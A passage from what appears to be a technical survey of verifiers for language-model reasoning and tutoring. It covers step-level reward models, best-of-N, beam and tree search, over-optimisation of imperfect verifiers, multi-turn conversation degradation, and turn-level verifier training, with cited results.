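Lightman and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The solution that the step verifier ranked highest was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The step verifier beat both the outcome verifier and a majority vote at every number of candidates, and its lead grew as the number rose. The two verifiers had been trained on different solutions, so the team also trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, with labels from the large step verifier. Training on step labels still gave better results. The scores are now of historical interest, but later work kept the basic design and looked for cheaper labels.

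### Where step labels come from

Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. This produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more out of each label, the team mostly showed people solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier. In a smaller experiment, selecting solutions in a similar way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

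*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used sampling instead of people to label each step. A language model finished the solution eight times from each step, and a program compared the final answers with the known answer. A step's soft label is the share of completions that end correctly, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

The soft label estimates the value function $V^{\pi}$ for the model that wrote the completions. It does not measure whether the step is correct, because a strong model may recover from a mistake and a weak one may fail after a good step. The hard label is also lenient. If a step leads to the right answer only 10% of the time, at least one of eight completions will succeed 57% of the time, so the step will be labeled good more often than not. Wang and colleagues still used hard labels because they fit ordinary language-model training.

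The verifier was useful despite this noise. When choosing among 256 solutions to each problem from a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model, it picked a correct one for 44.5% of the MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome verifier and 39.4% for a majority vote. On easier school problems, which take fewer steps, it beat the outcome verifier by only 1.4 points.

*ReST-MCTS* (2024) obtains labels from a tree search. The tree contains many continuations of the same opening, some of which reach the known answer, so the search can estimate the value of each step. A verifier trained on these estimates guides the next search, and good solutions are used to train the language model further. Between the first and second rounds, one model's average over three benchmarks rose from 27.6% to 29.0%. Another's rose from 24.8% to 26.5%, even though its score on MATH fell from 31.1% to 24.4%.

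Recent work has applied step labels outside mathematics and tried other ways of producing them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that when an agent acts in an environment, nobody can say for certain whether a single action was correct, so the action has to be judged by eventual outcomes. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a language model to label the steps of a system that looks up documents to answer questions. These labels agreed with the research team's own in 84% of cases. In a second audit, by a stronger language model, agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect) was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a thought added useful information. Judging whether a hint helps a student is closer to judging a reasoning step than to marking an answer.

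Formal tools may reduce this subjectivity, but they check only a translation of each step, and the translation can be faulty. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a mathematical argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and labels the step by whether the check succeeds. One sound step, which used the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, was labeled "incorrect" because its translation named a library theorem in a form that the installed version did not accept.

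### Verifiers that write or run tests before they score

A verifier can also reason in text before it gives a score. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents one for software agents, which are language models that fix reported bugs by editing a program's files. Running the program's tests requires installing everything the program depends on. Instead of running the tests, the verifier reads them and the proposed fix, reasons about what would happen, writes a simulated test report and then predicts a pass or a fail. It does this three times for each candidate, and the verdicts are averaged.

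On 500 real bug reports from GitHub, choosing among eight candidates in this way raised the share of bugs fixed from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier verifiers, which gave a yes-or-no judgement without writing a report, reached 59.4% and 59.6%. In a separate test with 4,000 training examples, letting the verifier reason first raised its accuracy from 58% to 71%. However, the 68.2% is an optimistic estimate of what selection can achieve in practice, because the verifier receives the reference fix, which a deployed agent would not have. Even with the reference fix, its verdicts matched the real tests only 75% of the time.

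*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs checks on each candidate's work and keeps the evidence. One language model breaks the work into claims. Another derives the requirements from the task statement without seeing the candidate's account, so a candidate cannot pass by addressing a narrower version of the task. Other models propose checks, run them and review the results. An ordinary program then combines the evidence into a verdict, from "verified" down to "refuted", and never counts a crashed check as a pass.

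The test used recorded attempts at 89 command-line tasks, five per task. Selection could make a difference on only 36 tasks, since on the others all five attempts had passed or all had failed. The new verifier succeeded on 30 of the 36. The same language model succeeded on 24 when it only read and scored the transcripts, and most of its scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. The comparison somewhat favors the new verifier because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed.

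The verifier also caught an error that the benchmark's official tests had missed. One task was to compute an eigenvector faster than a reference program. An attempt passed the official tests, but the verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one that gave a wrong result. When the verifier ran alongside a working agent, the agent solved 73 of 87 tasks instead of 63 but took about ten times as long, which is probably too slow for a student waiting for a hint.

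### Best-of-N, beam search and tree search

Once there is a verifier, the software still has to decide when to consult it and what to do with the scores.

Best-of-N consults it at the end:

1. The base model writes N complete solutions independently.
2. The verifier scores them.
3. The software returns the one with the highest score.

A majority vote, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer and needs no verifier. A weighted vote adds up the verifier's scores for all the solutions that reach the same answer, then returns the answer with the highest total.

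Beam search over steps consults the verifier along the way:

1. The software keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, called beams.
2. The base model writes several possible next steps for each beam.
3. The verifier scores all the extended solutions, and the software keeps the best ones as the new beams.
4. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

Beam search discards the rest for good, so it cannot return to a partial solution that looked poor at first. Tree search can, because it keeps every partial solution in a tree. In each round, the software starts at the problem and repeatedly moves to the most promising child until it reaches the end of a branch. The base model adds new steps there, the verifier scores them, and the software updates the statistics of every partial solution along the path. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token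 Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, describe a common rule that moves from a parent $p$ to the child $s$ with the highest

$$\frac{W(s)}{m_s} + C\,P(s \mid p)\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln m_p}{m_s}}$$

$W(s)$ is the sum of the scores in the part of the tree starting at $s$, $m_s$ is the number of partial solutions in it, and $P(s \mid p)$ favors children with high scores of their own. As in the search over tokens described earlier, the second term directs the search to parts of the tree it has explored little.

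The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends summarising a branch differently depending on the task. For code with reliable tests, the best result in a branch is a good summary, since one passing program is enough. In mathematics, where scores are noisier, the average is more stable.

### The same budget, spent differently

Suppose each of the assistant's eight reasoning steps is correct with probability 0.8, any mistake ruins the diagnosis, and the verifier is perfect. A single attempt succeeds with probability $0.8^8$, or 17%. Now suppose the assistant can write four times as many steps, 32 in all. If it writes four complete attempts, at least one is correct with probability $1 - (1 - 0.8^8)^4$, or 52%. If it instead writes each step four times and keeps a correct version, it succeeds with probability $(1 - 0.2^4)^8$, or about 99%.

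| When the verifier chooses among four versions | Steps written | Versions scored | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight steps | 32 | 4 | 52% |
| After every four steps | 32 | 8 | 77% |
| After every two steps | 32 | 16 | 93% |
| After every step | 32 | 32 | 99% |

Early checking helps because the assistant can discard a mistake before building on it. If it instead generates four complete attempts before any checking, one bad step can spoil an eight-step attempt even when the other seven steps are good.

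The advantage depends heavily on the verifier's accuracy, because errors compound over the eight steps. If the verifier led the assistant to a right step only 92% of the time, the whole diagnosis would succeed with probability $0.92^8$, or 51%. That is slightly below the success rate of choosing the best of four complete attempts with a perfect outcome verifier.

In practice, the gap between search and repeated sampling is much smaller than in this example. Miyamoto and colleagues gave each method the same number of output tokens. The table shows average accuracy on the hardest problems in a MATH test set, over budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens.

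| Base model | Best-of-N | Ordinary tree search | Budget-aware tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |

Ordinary tree search did worse than best-of-N with all three models. It often kept opening new branches when too few tokens remained to finish them. Miyamoto and colleagues' budget-aware version multiplies the second term of the formula by the share of the budget that is left, and favours deeper partial solutions as tokens run out. However, the budget doesn't include the verifier's computation, and a search that scores every step needs more of that than best-of-N does.

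The same team found a much larger advantage for tree search on physics problems, 23.7% against 14.7% with Qwen2.5-7B. But they had no step verifier for physics, so they scored each partial solution by completing it five times and comparing the results with the reference answer. The result fits the calculation above, in which search is worthwhile when the verifier is nearly perfect, but a deployed system could not use this verifier because it would not have the reference answers.

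Wei and colleagues reach a similar judgement from the wider literature. Tree search improves results substantially when a program can check the final answer, as in mathematics and coding, but usually only marginally in open-ended writing. They also advise against it for easy problems and when checking uses most of the computation. They suggest using roughly 20–30% of the computation for evaluation.

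### How often to check

In the eight-step example, more checking always helps because the verifier takes no time and is never wrong. A real verifier takes time to run, and there may be little new for it to score after a single step. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the changes in a verifier's score over two steps were smaller than 1% of the score's range.

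Their method, VG-Search, adds a checking interval $g$ to beam search:

1. The verifier scores all the candidates, and the software keeps the best $B_1$.
2. The base model extends each of these by $g - 1$ steps, without alternatives.
3. It then writes $B_2$ versions of the next step for each, and the cycle repeats.

With $g = 1$, this is ordinary beam search. Each cycle writes $B_1(g - 1 + B_2)$ steps and scores $B_1 B_2$ candidates. For an eight-step solution with four beams ($B_1 = 4$) and four versions ($B_2 = 4$), checking every step ($g = 1$) takes 128 written steps and 128 scores. Checking every second step takes 80 written steps and 64 scores, and checking every fourth step takes 56 and 32. A longer interval reduces both writing and scoring, and the saved compute can go toward more beams or a better verifier.

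The best interval between checks depended on the base model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a strong maths model, did best when the verifier checked every third step, with peak accuracy on MATH problems about 4 points higher than when it checked every step. A small general-purpose Llama model did best with a check at every step, presumably because it made mistakes more often.

The effect of difficulty is less clear. Within MATH, harder problems needed more frequent checks, but on AIME, a much harder competition, less frequent checks often did better when there was enough computation. Chen and colleagues suggest that wider exploration helps more on AIME problems, or that the verifier's step scores are less reliable there. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, and the two lead to different remedies.

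The team also compared a large verifier that checked every second step with a small one that checked every step. The large verifier led to higher accuracy once the compute budget was big enough. At that point, using extra computation for the larger verifier improved accuracy more than using it to generate more versions of each step.

A developer can set the interval between checks by starting with a check at every step and lengthening the interval as long as accuracy holds on a separate set of problems. Chen and colleagues did this for each level of difficulty. With 64 candidates, they reached 88.6% accuracy using 46% as much computation as beam search, compared with 87.0% for beam search and 87.6% for best-of-N.

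### Why more candidates can stop helping

The candidate with the highest score is often one that the verifier has overrated. Suppose the candidates' true quality and the verifier's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.141$. The highest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about $1.87 \times 0.141 \approx 0.26$ higher than an average candidate. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of that lead is error and the winner is actually only about 0.13 better.

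Adding candidates still helps in this example, but with diminishing returns. Going from 20 to 100 candidates takes five times the work and raises the winner's true lead from 0.13 to 0.18. Selection can do harm only if the verifier's errors are worse than random noise.

Suppose a blind spot makes the verifier overrate one candidate in a hundred, such as a confident, well-organised diagnosis of a bug that does not exist. This candidate's true quality is 0.3 below average, but its score is so high that it is chosen whenever it appears. The other candidates are as before.

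| Candidates | Winner's lead in score, no blind spot | True lead, no blind spot | Chance that a flawed candidate wins | True lead with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 4% | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 8% | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 18% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 63% | −0.13 |

With the blind spot, true quality peaks at about eight candidates, and with 100 it is lower than that of the assistant's first attempt. This over-optimisation can't be detected from the verifier's score, which keeps rising. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed in 2023 that best-of-N with learned reward models also lowers true quality beyond some number of candidates.

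Best-of-N does limit how far the output can move from the base model. Assume that no two replies have the same score, and take a reply that scores higher than a share $u$ of the base model's replies. It wins if it is in the pool and beats the other $N - 1$ candidates, so selection multiplies its probability by $N u^{N-1}$. The multiplier is never more than $N$. Averaging its logarithm over the winners gives the limit already mentioned for block-wise selection, and ties can only make the divergence smaller:

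$$D(\pi \,\|\, p) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The limit is 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for four candidates, 2.05 for 20, and 5.91 for 1,000. It rises slowly because each doubling of $N$ adds at most about 0.7 nats. Exponential tilting does not have this limit.

Selecting at every step quickly weakens this protection. Choosing the best of four at each of eight steps can move the output by $8 \times 0.64 \approx 5.1$ nats, as far as choosing the best of about 440 complete solutions. This is why stepwise selection does so well with a perfect verifier but is risky with an imperfect one. A low divergence doesn't guarantee quality either. In the table, the flawed candidate wins 18% of the time with 20 candidates, close to the formula's maximum of a twentyfold increase.

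### Overestimation in wide searches

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimate how wide a beam search should be. In their model, one of $n$ candidates is right and better than the others by $\Delta$, and each score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The more wrong candidates there are, the higher the luckiest one scores. On average, its score overtakes that of the right candidate when $n$ reaches about

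$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the right candidate is better by one standard deviation of the error, $\hat{n}$ is less than 3. It rises to about 8 at two standard deviations and about 91 at three, so a modest improvement in the verifier makes much wider searches worthwhile.

In Dalal and colleagues' model, choosing the highest-scoring candidate finds the right one more often than choosing at random, even beyond $\hat{n}$, so the model does not quite imply the harm they expect from search there. The formula is better read as showing when selection becomes unreliable. Developers cannot observe $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ directly, so they cannot simply calculate the right width.

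In the experiments, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered nearly 6,000 questions in ten subjects. The search kept up to four beams and generated as many possible next steps for each beam as there were beams, so the widest search compared 16 candidates at each step. Guiding the search with the Math-Shepherd verifier raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points over a single attempt. Guiding it with perplexity, a measure of the model's confidence in its own text, made no difference for one model and lowered accuracy by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two.

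Random errors cannot explain those losses, because if perplexity were unrelated to correctness, the search would in effect pick its steps at random and do as well as a single attempt. If the losses are real, wrong steps tended to get better perplexity scores than correct ones, which is the blind spot from the earlier example on a larger scale. The evidence for the losses is not strong, since the standard errors at the widest setting were 3.4 and 2.7 points. The experiments also stopped at four beams because wider searches took too long, so they do not show where the step verifier would have begun to fail.

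*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of harm. It used a verifier trained on mathematics to guide a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on five sets of problems. Beam search with five beams did better than a single attempt on the two maths sets but worse on the other three, although it generated 34 times as many tokens.

| Problems | One attempt | Majority vote of 25 | Beam search with step scores | Stochastic guidance |
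|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 70.6% | 76.5% | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 33.6% | 38.7% | 38.5% | 45.0% |
| ScienceQA | 56.0% | 63.4% | 44.8% | 70.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.1% | 46.6% | 31.1% | 54.5% |
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 44.2% | 56.0% | 38.0% | 64.5% |
| Average | 47.9% | 56.2% | 46.0% | 63.1% |

### Sampling by score instead of taking the maximum

The last column of the table shows the remedy that Fadeeva and colleagues propose, which gives each proposed step two scores. $V$ estimates whether the step is correct, and $Q$ estimates whether a solution that continues from it will reach the right answer. The difference matters because a step that only restates the problem is correct but makes no progress. They trained $Q$ on sampled completions, much as Wang and colleagues did, but used the share of completions that succeeded as the target.

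The procedure builds five solutions separately:

1. The base model proposes a next step.
2. The software accepts it with probability $(V Q)^{\alpha}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means stricter selection.
3. If it rejects the step, the base model proposes another, up to five in all.
4. If it rejects all five, it draws one of them at random, with better odds for higher scores.
5. When the five solutions are complete, a majority vote decides the answer.

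With $\alpha = 1$, a step with $V = 0.9$ and $Q = 0.8$ has a 72% chance of acceptance, and a step with the same $V$ but $Q = 0.4$ has a 36% chance. An overrated step is therefore more likely to be accepted, but it won't necessarily appear in all five solutions. If it leads only some of them to a wrong answer, the vote can correct the error. The procedure approximates exponential tilting, applied to whole steps instead of tokens.

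Much of the table's improvement over beam search, from 46.0% to 63.1%, comes from a better score and from voting rather than from random acceptance. Beam search guided by $Q$ instead of $V$, followed by a majority vote, averaged 60.7%. Stochastic guidance at its best setting, $\alpha = 10$, scored 2.4 points higher but used about a third more computation. At $\alpha = 5$, it averaged 61.9%.

The verifier also requires a lot of computation in this experiment because it is far larger than the base model. The team estimated that a majority vote of 25 unverified solutions took less than a sixth as much computation as stochastic guidance. They did not test a vote that used as much computation as stochastic guidance, though it could have included more than 100 solutions. The results support random acceptance over always taking the highest score, but they do not show that random acceptance is the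 best use of a fixed amount of computation.

Before running a wide search, a developer can compare a two-beam search with a single attempt on a sample of problems, as Dalal and colleagues suggest. If the search does no better, the verifier is probably too unreliable for a wider one. Another warning sign is a tiny gap between the two highest scores. In one subject, the gap was below 0.1 in 44% of the choices guided by perplexity. If the small search does help, the developer can add candidates as long as a separate measure of quality, such as tests not used in the selection, keeps improving.

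The coding assistant can check whether it has found the bug by running the student's function on a few lists of rainfall figures. It can also use a majority vote to decide which line is at fault. Neither method works for choosing among several hints, because hints have no common final answer to count and no test to pass before the student replies.

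## Why methods for single answers fall short in conversation

A hint's worth depends on what the student does with it, and the methods described so far make no provision for that.

### Why research began with static tasks

Li and colleagues note in their survey of multi-turn interaction that early work on testing and improving language models concentrated on single prompts. This was a sensible place to start because a program can compare an answer with the known one or run tests on code, so labeling takes almost no work. Every team can use the same few hundred problems and compare results. An attempt needs no human participant, and a failed one wastes only computation.

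Human participants cost much more than simulated users. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, paid participants $10 for each conversation with a writing assistant, and the conversations took 28 minutes on average. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, had a language model play the user and ran more than 200,000 conversations for about $5,000. At $10 each, those conversations would have cost more than $2 million. Stored conversations are also cheap, but they make the task static again.

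### What changes when a person answers

A maths problem has a fixed and complete prompt, whereas a student asking for help with an assignment rarely gives all the relevant information in the first message. For example, the student may not mention what the assignment says about missing readings until the assistant asks. The assistant's replies therefore affect which messages it has to answer later, and the verifier has to score replies to messages that nobody could have collected beforehand.

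Discarding failed attempts still works within a turn. Gao and colleagues point out that software can even return to any earlier point in a conversation by feeding the saved text back to the model. But this can't undo what the student has done with the advice, such as pasting it into the assignment. A reply that the student has read also stays in the model's input for the next reply. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real chat. A user asked for code that used UMAP, a technique for mapping complex data, and later wanted t-SNE, a similar technique, instead. The model copied a distance setting from its UMAP code into the new code, where it caused a bug. With the old reply removed, the model wrote correct code.

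The outcome is also unknown until late in the conversation. The course runs its tests after the eighth turn, so anyone who labels replies before then has to guess. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this biases ordinary preference data. People who compare two replies cannot see what a clarifying question would have led to, so they may prefer a complete answer that presumes too much. Zhang and colleagues instead simulated the user's response to each question and judged the answer that followed. With three base models, training on these labels improved F1, a measure of how well the answers matched those that users wanted, by 4–5% over training on ordinary labels.

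In the eight-step diagnosis described earlier, the assistant made every mistake. In a tutoring session, the outcome also depends on factors outside the assistant's control. A student can miss a good hint because they are tired, or fix the bug after a poor hint because a friend explained it. The final test result is therefore a noisy label for any one of the eight replies. Math-Shepherd reduced such noise by completing each partial solution eight times, but a student cannot repeat the same conversation eight times from the same point.

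### When the better reply leads to the worse conversation

Suppose the student writes that the function goes wrong when a reading is missing. The assistant could assume that a missing reading ends a dry spell and explain in full how to handle it, or ask what the assignment says about missing readings. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Score now | Score for what follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
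| Full answer | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Clarifying question | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A response-level verifier, which scores the reply alone, picks the full answer. But asking the question earns a higher total reward over the conversation, even when later rewards are discounted, as long as the discount factor is above 0.6.

More candidates make this worse. If the base model generates the question in 30% of its replies, the average total without selection is 1.16. With four candidates, the response-level verifier selects the question only if all four are questions, which happens less than 1% of the time, so the average falls to 1.10. A verifier that scored the totals would select the question whenever at least one candidate is a question, which happens 76% of the time, for an average of 1.25.

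This differs from the over-optimisation described earlier, which comes from errors in the score. Here the verifier scores the reply itself correctly, so a more accurate verifier for the same task would not help.

Wu and colleagues give a programming example of this. A user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provided the function immediately, but the code also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. Another reply was a question about the user's requirements. A language model judging helpfulness scored the first reply higher. Both replies scored zero on code correctness alone, since the first reply's code was wrong and the second contained none. When the score included two or three simulated further turns, the question scored much higher than the immediate answer. This is a single, hand-picked case, but in the team's document-editing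 experiments, training on scores that included later turns also gave better results than training on immediate scores.

### Small departures add up

Selection also changes the conversations in which the verifier has to work. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that the divergence between whole conversations is the expected sum of the divergences at each turn:

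$$D_{\text{conversation}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

The average is over conversations with the steered assistant. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the assistant's replies and the student's messages. Given the same history, the student responds the same way whether or not the assistant is steered, so the student's factors cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum.

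Best-of-20 sampling can move the distribution of one reply by at most 2.05 nats of KL divergence from the base model. Over eight turns, the limit is 16.4 nats, which is also the limit for choosing the best of about 35 million complete conversations, although the base model writes only 160 replies. The actual divergence can be much smaller. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the base model has only two equally likely replies, the divergence stays below 0.7 nats per reply however many candidates it writes.

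By the sixth turn, the history contains five selected replies and the student's reactions to them. If a verifier was trained on ordinary conversations, its training data may include few such histories, which would make its scores least reliable on them.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on how much this drift can matter. Suppose two ways of replying, such as the base model with and without steering, differ by $\varepsilon$ at each turn. (Here $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, averaged over the base model's conversations.) If the reward at each turn is between $-R$ and $R$, the expected total rewards differ by at most

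$$R \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\varepsilon = R\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

For eight turns this is $36R\varepsilon$, compared with $8R\varepsilon$ if each turn started from an ordinary history. The first figure is larger because an early change can affect every later turn. Wang and colleagues give the example of a maths tutor trained only on expert transcripts. Once the tutor makes a mistake, the conversation no longer resembles those transcripts, and the tutor has not been trained to recover. The formula gives a worst case, and real conversations may drift less. For example, if a student ignores an odd reply and pastes the next error message, the conversation becomes ordinary again.

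Gao and colleagues provide some experimental support. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on its own conversations with a simulated user. It did better than models trained by methods that treat the history as fixed, especially in later turns, and in long conversations it beat a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. They retrained the model rather than selecting among candidate responses, and GPT-4 judged the results, but the findings suggest that a verifier should also learn from the steered assistant's own conversations.

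### How much worse models do over several turns

Laban and colleagues directly measured how spreading an instruction over a conversation affects models' performance. They took 600 complete instructions for six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems, and split each into pieces. One problem, about how long it takes to make 60 snowballs when some of them melt, became five short messages. The first contained the question, and the others gave facts such as the rate of melting. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models each attempted every instruction ten times in this conversational form, ten times in its original form and ten times with all the pieces in a single bulleted message.

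The bulleted version kept 95% of the original performance on average, so splitting the instructions had lost little information. Spreading the pieces over several turns cut performance by 39%, even though the conversation ended as a success as soon as the model gave a correct answer, which allowed it several tries. These are some of the results for writing code:

| Model | Whole instruction | Bulleted message | Several turns |
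|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| o3 | 86.4% | 87.2% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |

The models often proposed a full solution too early, guessed the missing details and then kept relying on those guesses. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages caused the problem. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59% to 65%, far below the 93% it reached when given the whole instruction at once.

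A model's score in its best tenth of attempts fell by only 16%, but the gap between its good and bad attempts at the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. The base models could therefore often produce a successful conversation, so a verifier could improve results by selecting better replies. However, it has to select them one at a time as the conversation proceeds, because a real user will not repeat the conversation ten times.

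Newer models still lose performance. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models and found losses of 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with whole instructions but not the smallest loss. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the 2025 experiment, where GPT-4o lost about 28 points. In the 2026 experiment, Luna's loss was still about 70% of GPT-4o's.

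The same team tested whether the models' own earlier replies caused the failures. They took finished conversations, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final reply again. On tasks with a right or wrong outcome, this fixed 51% of the failures but made 15% of the successes fail. It helped greatly on tasks that required calling software tools but hurt on coding tasks, where earlier drafts are presumably useful.

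They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements were luck, because they tried about six replacements per conversation. When they repeated 60 of the most influential replacements, only 72% had the same kind of effect in all three runs. The experiment also kept the user's messages fixed, so it measured only how earlier replies affect the model.

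Results from other subjects are similar, with exceptions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds a loss on questions that require combining several facts, even when the model can look up documents. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score drops from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. Follow-up questions may be harder, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison on identical tasks. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tests whether models decline to choose when they should, with the possible answers presented either together or one after another. Presenting them one after another lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 29.4 points and GPT-4o's by 16.8, but GPT-5.2's by only 2.3.

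Researchers disagree about how well simulation results apply to real users. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated user always eventually supplied everything the model needed. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated user did not correct the model's wrong assumptions, as a real one might. It attributes the failures to misread intentions rather than a lack of ability, and reports that rewriting the user's messages recovers much of the lost performance.

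### When a score for the reply is enough

A response-level verifier picks the right reply whenever the higher-scoring candidate's immediate advantage is larger than any disadvantage it has later in the conversation. This includes the case where the rest of the conversation goes equally well whichever candidate the assistant sends.

In some conversations, the turns are nearly independent. When Laban and colleagues had two models translate a document a few sentences at a time, quality did not fall, because each part could be translated largely on its own. Huang and colleagues studied real chats and found that 36.4% of the later user messages made sense without any of the history. Keeping only the most recent exchange, or one-sentence summaries of the assistant's replies, often gave answers as good as keeping everything, including with GPT-5.2. Deleting the whole history made the answers substantially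 worse.

These findings show how much a reply depends on earlier turns, but a verifier must also account for how much the reply affects later ones. The student's next message may be clear by itself, yet the student may have sent it only because the last hint was confusing. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour such as flattery, doesn't measure this kind of effect either. Its rankings of models on opening messages and in longer conversations largely match, with a correlation of 0.73, but the models reply to recorded histories, so their replies don't change later turns.

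The base model may also learn to plan ahead without steering. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to wait for missing information, then answer as if they had received it all at once. On maths problems split over several turns, the models reached 92–100% of their original single-message performance. If ordinary training works this well more widely, conversations will need less steering.

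A short-sighted verifier can still hurt results when the base model is better. If the model asks the clarifying question in 90% of its replies, there is an 81% chance that at least one of sixteen candidates is a full answer, and the verifier will pick it. Selection then lowers the average total from 1.28 to 1.14. Rewarding questions for their own sake does not solve the problem either. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that penalizes models for the turns they use, K2-Think V2 succeeded relatively often but received a strongly negative reward, partly because it took too many turns.

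A developer can find out which case applies by randomly assigning students to three groups and comparing how many in each pass the final tests. One group gets replies from the base model alone, one gets replies selected by a response-level verifier, and one gets replies selected by a verifier that also scores what follows. If both kinds of selection raise the pass rate equally, the response-level score is enough. If the base model alone does as well as either, selection is wasting computation. The clearest sign of short-sighted selection would be that replies score higher but fewer students pass. About 100 conversations per group would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the first tutoring example (55% against 74%), but detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,400 per group.

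## Training a verifier to score each turn

To judge a reply by where it leads, a verifier has to learn from whole conversations and their outcomes. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Training Turn-by-Turn Verifiers for Dialogue Tutoring Agents*, trained one for a coding tutor called TRAVER (Trace-and-Verify), which helps students complete functions in real Python projects. The rainfall example resembles this system.

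### How the tutor picks a reply

TRAVER has more information than the student. Its prompt contains the task, the surrounding code, the steps of a reference solution and the other parts of the project that the solution uses (its dependencies). Each step or dependency is a "knowledge component", one thing the student has to understand. An average task has about nine steps and three or four dependencies.

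At each turn, the system works as follows:

1. The base model reads the conversation and its own previous estimate, then marks each component as known or unknown. It may mark a component as known only if the student has shown that they understand it. Researchers call this knowledge tracing.
2. The base model writes N candidate replies, with an instruction to concentrate on the unknown components.
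3. The verifier scores each candidate from the task, the conversation so far and the candidate itself.
4. The software sends the candidate with the highest score.

In the rainfall task, the components might include resetting the counter on a rainy day, checking the last spell after the loop and handling an empty list. If the student's messages show only the first, the candidates should address the other two. The verifier does not receive the list of known components, so it must infer the student's understanding from the conversation.

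The verifier is Mistral-7B, a small language model, with an extra layer that outputs a number.

### Turning one outcome into turn labels

For training, every reply needs a target score. Wang and colleagues spread the final test result over the turns with a formula adapted from ReST-MCTS, the tree-search method described earlier:

$$v_t = \max\left(v_{t-1} + \frac{1 - v_{t-1}}{d_t + 1}\,(2o_t - 1),\; 0\right), \qquad v_0 = 0$$

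- $v_t$ is the label for turn $t$, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for progress towards the goal.
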